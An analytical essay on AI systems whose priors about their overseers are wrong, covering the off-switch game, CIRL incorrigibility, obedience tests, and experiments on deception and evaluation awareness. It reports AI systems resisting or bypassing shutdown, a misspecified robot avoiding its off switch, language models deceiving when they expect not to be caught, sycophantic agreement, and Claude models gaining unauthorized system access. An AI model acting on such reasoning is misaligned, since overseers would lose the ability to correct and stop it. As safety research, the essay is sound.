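*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a proof that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even the rule about repeated digits. The proof uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free digits, so that the predictor keeps giving the repeated digits a probability well below 1. Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster that converges to a broad class of partial descriptions. Kusum proved a similar result for a Solomonoff-style predictor with a reflective oracle, covering any description that sets computable upper and lower limits on the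 probability of the next digit.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy, which moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest limit. With the oracle, the corrected copy is itself one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the copy's only by a fixed amount. Each forecast outside the limits adds to the expected gap, so large violations must eventually stop. If the limits take K bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that miss them by more than ε is at most

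(K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the limits. For K + C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3,500 forecasts, even if an adversary controls everything that the description leaves open. The theorem concerns forecasts rather than actions, and no computer can run the predictor.

### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems. When they gave it a single distribution, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent on four two-armed slot machines.

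Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a machine with two arms, whose chances of paying 1 could change before every pull by an unknown mechanism. The first arm's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it would average 0.3 less per pull than with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that was certain the first arm was better could average 0.5 less. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted values would also have chosen the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, so the result mainly shows how much a Bayesian's choice can depend on the prior.

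Another test used Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

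In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two arms without knowing which was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm was also a trap that occasionally subtracted 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse of the two cases. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent got than the best policy would have given someone who knew the true world.

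| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
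| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than an ordinary Bayesian agent with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the ordinary Bayesian agent. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which it chose the worse arm 99 times.

These experiments don't test what happens when the truth is missing from the hypothesis space, because every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. Even the worst Bayesian prior was mild enough to give the true kind a probability of 1 per cent. A single loss of 1,000 would have convinced that agent that the world was risky, since such a loss was impossible in a safe one, but that loss was itself the catastrophe.

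### The set is still a frame

All these rules still depend on a frame that the agent has fixed beforehand, whether a set of distributions, a set of models with a penalty, or a list of partial descriptions. If every distribution in the engineer's set assumes that the gauge is live, the worst case over that set doesn't include a replay.

Defenders can reply that a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one. A complete hypothesis about the boiler is false if it is wrong about any detail, including the gauge. "The pressure stays below 8 bar as long as the relief valve works" can be true whether the gauge is live, replaying old readings or connected to the boiler next door. The engineer can rely on it without having thought of any of these cases, which is a real advantage because her set can then contain the truth even though she couldn't have described it. But the description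 still has to be true. If the valve is stuck, the guarantee no longer applies, and the rule gives her no way to detect this.

Less specific descriptions are less likely to be wrong but lead to more cautious choices. If the engineer allowed any probability of danger from 0 to 1, she would always shut the boiler down. If shutting it down could also be disastrous, say because it heats a hospital in winter, every action might have an equally bad worst case, and the rule would not help her choose.

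Caution can also keep an agent from using or gathering evidence. On the machine with changing chances, the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first had paid more for years. That is wise if an adversary sets the chances but wasteful otherwise. In the trap experiment, the agent could have learned that a world was safe only by repeatedly pulling the arm that might cause a catastrophe. The reported figures suggest that in a risky world each pull of that arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that rate, even a Bayesian who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the world is risky would need about 450 harmless pulls to reach even odds.

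## What an AI system assumes about its overseers

In the trap experiment, nobody could warn an agent before it pulled the dangerous arm. Real AI systems usually have overseers, people who instruct them and can switch them off. An agent can learn from its overseers' instructions, but what it learns depends on its oversight assumptions, which are what it takes as given about the overseers, such as what they may want and how often they make mistakes. If an assumption is wrong, the agent may misread an instruction meant to correct it.

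### The off-switch game

A robot can't achieve anything while it is off, so a robot with almost any goal has some reason to disable its off switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell was one of the team that looked for a robot without this incentive. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot whose only goal is to do what a certain human wants, although it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

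1. act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it;
2. tell her its plan and wait, so that she can allow the action or switch the robot off;
3. switch itself off.

Let U be the value of the action to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. Switching off is worth 0. If she is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is therefore

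Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, because choosing the better of U and 0 in each case is at least as good on average as making the same choice in every case. It is positive if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad for her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Rob is therefore 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, and booking it at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 0.9 chance that she says yes to a booking worth 45 on average, and otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the unwanted bookings that Alice would prevent.

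The robot waits because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth the value of acting at once multiplied by the chance that she let the action go ahead, so the robot would do better to bypass her. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason not to wait. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot must model its own uncertainty about the human's preferences to stay under the supervision of an imperfect human. But a robot with no idea what the human wants can't do anything useful for her, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend an "appropriate level" of uncertainty.

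### When the answer may be misleading

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Neth shows how little unreliability it takes for Rob to stop deferring to an adult. Suppose that with probability ε Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants, perhaps because the line is bad or because she is deceiving herself. Then

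value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

The limit depends on Rob's prior. Let G be the expected gain from wanted bookings, here 40.5, and L the expected loss from unwanted ones, here 0.5. Rob does better to defer only if ε is below L/(L + G). In one of Russell's examples, the booking's value ranges from −40 to 60, with L = 8 and G = 18. Rob would then defer unless more than about 31 per cent of answers were misleading. The surer Rob is that Alice wants the hotel, the fewer misleading answers it takes to make asking worse than booking without asking. For any positive ε, a confident enough prior would lead Rob to book without asking.

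Whether Rob defers also depends on the kind of mistakes Rob expects Alice to make. In Neth's model, Alice is equally likely to err whether she would love the hotel or barely notice it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If Alice erred this way, Rob would defer in the −10 to 90 example as long as she got less than about 8 per cent of her answers wrong.

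Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result on deference to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved a version in 1967, showing that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will conditionalize. Rob meets these conditions, so he should always be willing to hear Alice's answer. But deferring also requires him to do what she says, so he can no longer hear "no" and book anyway.

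Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no. The probability that she would in fact like the hotel is then

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A booking she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob will therefore book whichever answer she gives. This makes listening worth 40, the same as not asking, while deferring is worth 39.7. Neth calls Rob's willingness to listen "cold comfort".

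Rob's prior is mild in this example. If Alice refused a second time, and her mistakes were independent, the probability that she would like the hotel would fall to about 0.4 per cent and Rob would give up the idea. But if Rob books without asking, Rob won't hear even the first refusal. And if Alice is deceiving herself, she may well give the same wrong answer twice, so the second refusal would be much weaker evidence than Rob supposed.

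Rob may be right not to defer. If Alice's answers are sometimes wrong and Rob has good reason to be confident, booking the hotel is better for her on average. Neth agrees, provided that the prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences correctly in advance. If people's answers can mislead, designers have to get the prior over those preferences right instead, which is presumably just as hard. The danger is greater when the action is irreversible. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and an AI system could be confident enough to carry it out without asking.

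Neth also doubts that every AI system would value learning. Good's theorem fails for some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or that use sets of probabilities, like the player who would pay not to hear whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn was yellow. It can also fail for an agent that isn't certain it will conditionalize. Exact conditionalization takes so much computation that a real system has good reason to doubt it will always succeed.

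People may also look less reliable than they are because of how developers question them. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who has to choose between two answers she can't rank may choose differently on different days. A system that assumes she can rank every pair will treat these differences as mistakes. By Neth's reasoning, it will then have less reason to defer to her on other matters too.

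Even a perfectly rational overseer may lack information that the AI system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has written code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The assistant knows only which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally probable, and running the code has these values:

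| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version refuses, because she would lose 1 on average by running the code. A user with the new version agrees and gains 2 on average, so always asking is worth 1 on average across users. The pair can get 1.75 if the assistant instead runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The assistant and the user are both rational and want the same thing. Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information never lowers the best value the pair can achieve, but it can lead the assistant to ask less often.

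### A wrong list of what people might want

Rob's list of what Alice might want was correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows what can happen when such a list is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values from how she behaves. In Carey's example, the human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only she knows its value. The robot must choose between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the risky path at 2 + 52θ.

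| | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Risky path, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, value under the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the correct formula takes an order to use the safe path as strong evidence that θ is 1, and obeys. Under the faulty formula, the risky path is better whatever θ is, so the robot expects the human to order the risky path. If she orders the safe path, the robot treats this as a mistake that is equally likely for both values of θ, so it learns nothing about θ from the order. It would choose the risky path even if it learned θ in some other way.

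There is a 5 per cent chance that the formula is faulty and θ is 1. In that case the human loses 50, which lowers her expected result by 2.5. No possible result is worth more than 2, so she can't make up the loss. Her expected result is at best about −1.05, whatever orders she gives. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot estimates that carrying on is worth at least 2.

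The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants and updates on her orders, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it gives the correct formula a probability of zero, so its prior is frame-sealing, and her orders can't raise that probability.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe path and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where she could stop it, because a faulty robot will take that route in case she orders a shutdown by mistake.

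Carey tries to remove this incentive by changing the robot's rewards. If the robot gets 100 for shutting down, even a correct robot goes to the off switch, and the human gets nothing. Another idea is to give the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Tiny differences in reward then determine its behaviour. If the detour lowers its reward by 0.01, it stays where the human can stop it, but if the detour raises its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it takes the detour.

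### Tests of the robot's own model

A robot might notice that its model of people is wrong without knowing what is missing, just as the engineer could notice that her boiler's two instruments disagreed. The early tests of this idea used simple simulations and robot arms. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives an order each round and decides whether to follow it. The robot assumes that the human values each action by a weighted sum of the action's features, and infers the weights from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake.

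A robot that considers exactly the features its overseer cares about eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to disregard her mistaken orders. If it also considers some irrelevant features, it becomes more obedient but still does better than the robot that always obeys. If it leaves out features she cares about, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than if it had followed every order.

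Milli and colleagues guard against this by having the robot follow every order during a trial period, which lasts ten rounds in their simulations. After each order, the robot finds the weights that make that order, considered alone, most probable, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. Some set of weights can usually explain a single order. But suppose the robot scores three actions on two features, as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both others, so an order to take it suggests that the human cares about something the robot doesn't measure. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. This robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and just as well when it had the full set.

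The check relies on the robot ignoring its prior. A fully Bayesian robot might reject a first order that its model can explain because the prior made the necessary weights improbable, so the rejection wouldn't be a sign of missing features. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple test would work for such a robot.

Carey replies that a robot can pass the trial and still be badly wrong. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same. During the trial, the robot predicts her choices perfectly. Afterwards it tries to copy them, but carries out the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, it will never obey her instructions to shut down. This is the limit set by equivalent predictions, since the robot's records are the same whichever of the two actions she chooses.

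Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a more Bayesian check. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses mentions the distance to the table. The robot infers both what she wants, θ, and a number β that measures how closely her behaviour fits that hypothesis. If a movement u has cost C(u) under θ, the robot takes her probability of choosing it to be

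P(u | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β C(u)).

A β of 0 means that she moves at random, and a large β means that she nearly always picks the cheapest movement.

For example, suppose she can push the arm in three ways, and that under every hypothesis the push she makes has a cost of 1, while the other two have costs of 0 and 2. The probability of that push is about 0.047 if β is 3, and 1/3 if β is 0. Each such push multiplies the odds of β = 0 over β = 3 by about 7, so three pushes multiply them by about 350. A low β under every θ is a sign that none of the hypotheses fits. The robot can then stop and ask what she means, or learn less from her pushes. Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints and found that it helped the robot recognize when it couldn't explain what people were doing.

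They acknowledge that their robot used only a few features, and that with a richer set of hypotheses, one hypothesis will often fit a handful of pushes by accident. More varied data would help. The robot also can't tell whether its hypotheses are wrong or its model of how people choose is wrong. This matters in the off-switch game, where the robot should defer more if β is low because it doesn't understand what the person wants, but less if β is low because the person acts almost at random. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand how the robot should interpret a low β.

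### Beliefs about being caught

An AI system may also make assumptions about how closely its overseers are watching. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues, whose procedure for finding persistent actions builds on Berk–Nash equilibrium, applied that theory to an agent that can act honestly or deceive. Honesty always pays V_H. Deception pays a larger amount, V_S, if nobody detects it, and a much smaller one, V_F, if somebody does. The agent gains by deceiving as long as it thinks the probability of detection is below

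(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

With payoffs of 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for detection, this threshold is 90/200, or 0.45.

Xu and colleagues confine the agent's belief about the risk to an interval. If the agent keeps deceiving, its belief settles on the point in the interval closest to the true risk. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 0.1 and the true risk is 0.9. The agent comes to believe that the risk is 0.1 and that deception is worth 80 on average, when it is actually worth −80. An agent that never deceives learns nothing about the risk, so it may keep any belief in the interval.

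If the true risk is above the threshold, the agent's long-run behaviour depends only on where the interval lies. The table compares the theory's predictions with how six language models behaved in a simulated security game.

| Beliefs allowed | Prediction when the true risk is above 0.45 | Behaviour of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Always deceives | Deceived almost every time, even when detection was certain |
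| 0.1 to 0.6 | Can settle on honesty, but deception can also recur | Deceived some of the time, and less as the true risk rose |
| 0.9 to 1 | Always honest | Almost never deceived, even when there was no risk |

The models included GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the model's ten most recent results. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on an agent's priors than on the actual risks it faces.

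The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the prompts dictated the beliefs. One prompt told the model that it put the risk below 10 per cent and rarely changed its mind, "even after failures". Another told the model that it put the risk above 90 per cent and that safety was its highest priority. A third told the model to work out how often it had been caught and then move the figure into the range from 0.10 to 0.60. The models may have just followed these instructions, so the results don't show that a language model has such an interval when the prompt doesn't describe one.

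A second experiment is more informative because its prompt didn't specify a belief. A user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. Its goal was to earn approval, and the experimenters varied how often each response earned it. In the theory, the agent wrongly assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose agreeing succeeds 60 per cent of the time and correcting 80 per cent. An agent that has only agreed will expect corrections to succeed 40 per cent of the time, so it will keep agreeing.

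As the theory predicts, models often stuck with agreement when both responses usually won approval, and they switched back and forth most when both usually failed. But a much simpler habit, repeating whatever has just worked and changing whatever hasn't, would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models share the agent's mistaken assumption about users.

### Deference by rule

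Xu and colleagues propose to make AI systems safer by restricting what they can believe. For instance, a system could include a risk estimator that can't report a risk below a certain level. This would amount to deliberately installing a frame-sealing prior. How much this protects depends on the payoffs. If successful deception had a payoff of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to about 0.99, so an agent that put the risk of detection at 0.9 would deceive.

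Carey would instead restrict what the system can do. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system when it received one. Programmers could verify its code rigorously, and it would work even if the system's prior and reward formula were wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to damage the module or avoid it, as the faulty robot did by taking a detour. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

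Benavoli and colleagues build the rule into the agent's preferences. If evading a shutdown carries a finite penalty, an agent will evade it whenever the task is worth more than the penalty. They therefore give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for ignoring one. This solves the problem when the agent knows that it has received such an instruction. But if the agent is never quite certain whether it has, absolute priority implies that it should give up any amount of useful work to make even a tiny reduction in the chance that it has missed a command.

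A written instruction to allow shutdown doesn't guarantee this sort of deference. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to override other instructions.

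An agent with a fixed rule to obey can't correct people's mistakes. It also can't check the rule from the inside, because nothing it observes counts for or against obeying. Overseers can check the rule by inspecting the code, or by giving the command and watching what happens. If deference depends on a prior, checking it is much harder, because overseers need to know how the agent would weigh an order against everything else it believes, including in situations they haven't tested.

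A fixed rule seems better for shutdown commands in most cases. A needless shutdown usually does little harm, and people can reverse it, whereas the harm from ignoring a necessary one may be permanent. The case for the rule is weaker if stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway. For everyday instructions, such as those about hotel bookings, an agent's ability to recognize its user's mistakes is more valuable, and a wrong prior would do less harm.

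### What the overseers assume

Overseers who test an AI system from the outside usually assume that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on its own alignment assessment. The company lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

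Suppose an overseer is 90 per cent sure that a model always behaves well. The alternative is that it misbehaves in one situation out of 20, but never when it detects a test. The model then behaves well in 100 independent tests. If a model that sometimes misbehaves would never detect a test, this record raises the odds that the model always behaves well from 9 to 1 to about 1,500 to 1. If it would detect nine tests out of ten, the odds rise only to about 15 to 1. If it would detect every test, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many tests the model passes.

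According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. That influence makes this kind of inference harder. To allow for it, overseers would need to know how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, and cheema says that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate.

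A model can also go wrong by believing what its overseers tell it about a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed this statement would have had no reason to think its targets were real. The overseers believed it too, and their first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

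A model that treated the statement as evidence and kept some probability that it was false could have learned from signs that the systems were real. But the same doubt could lead it to discount a true statement that a situation is not a test.
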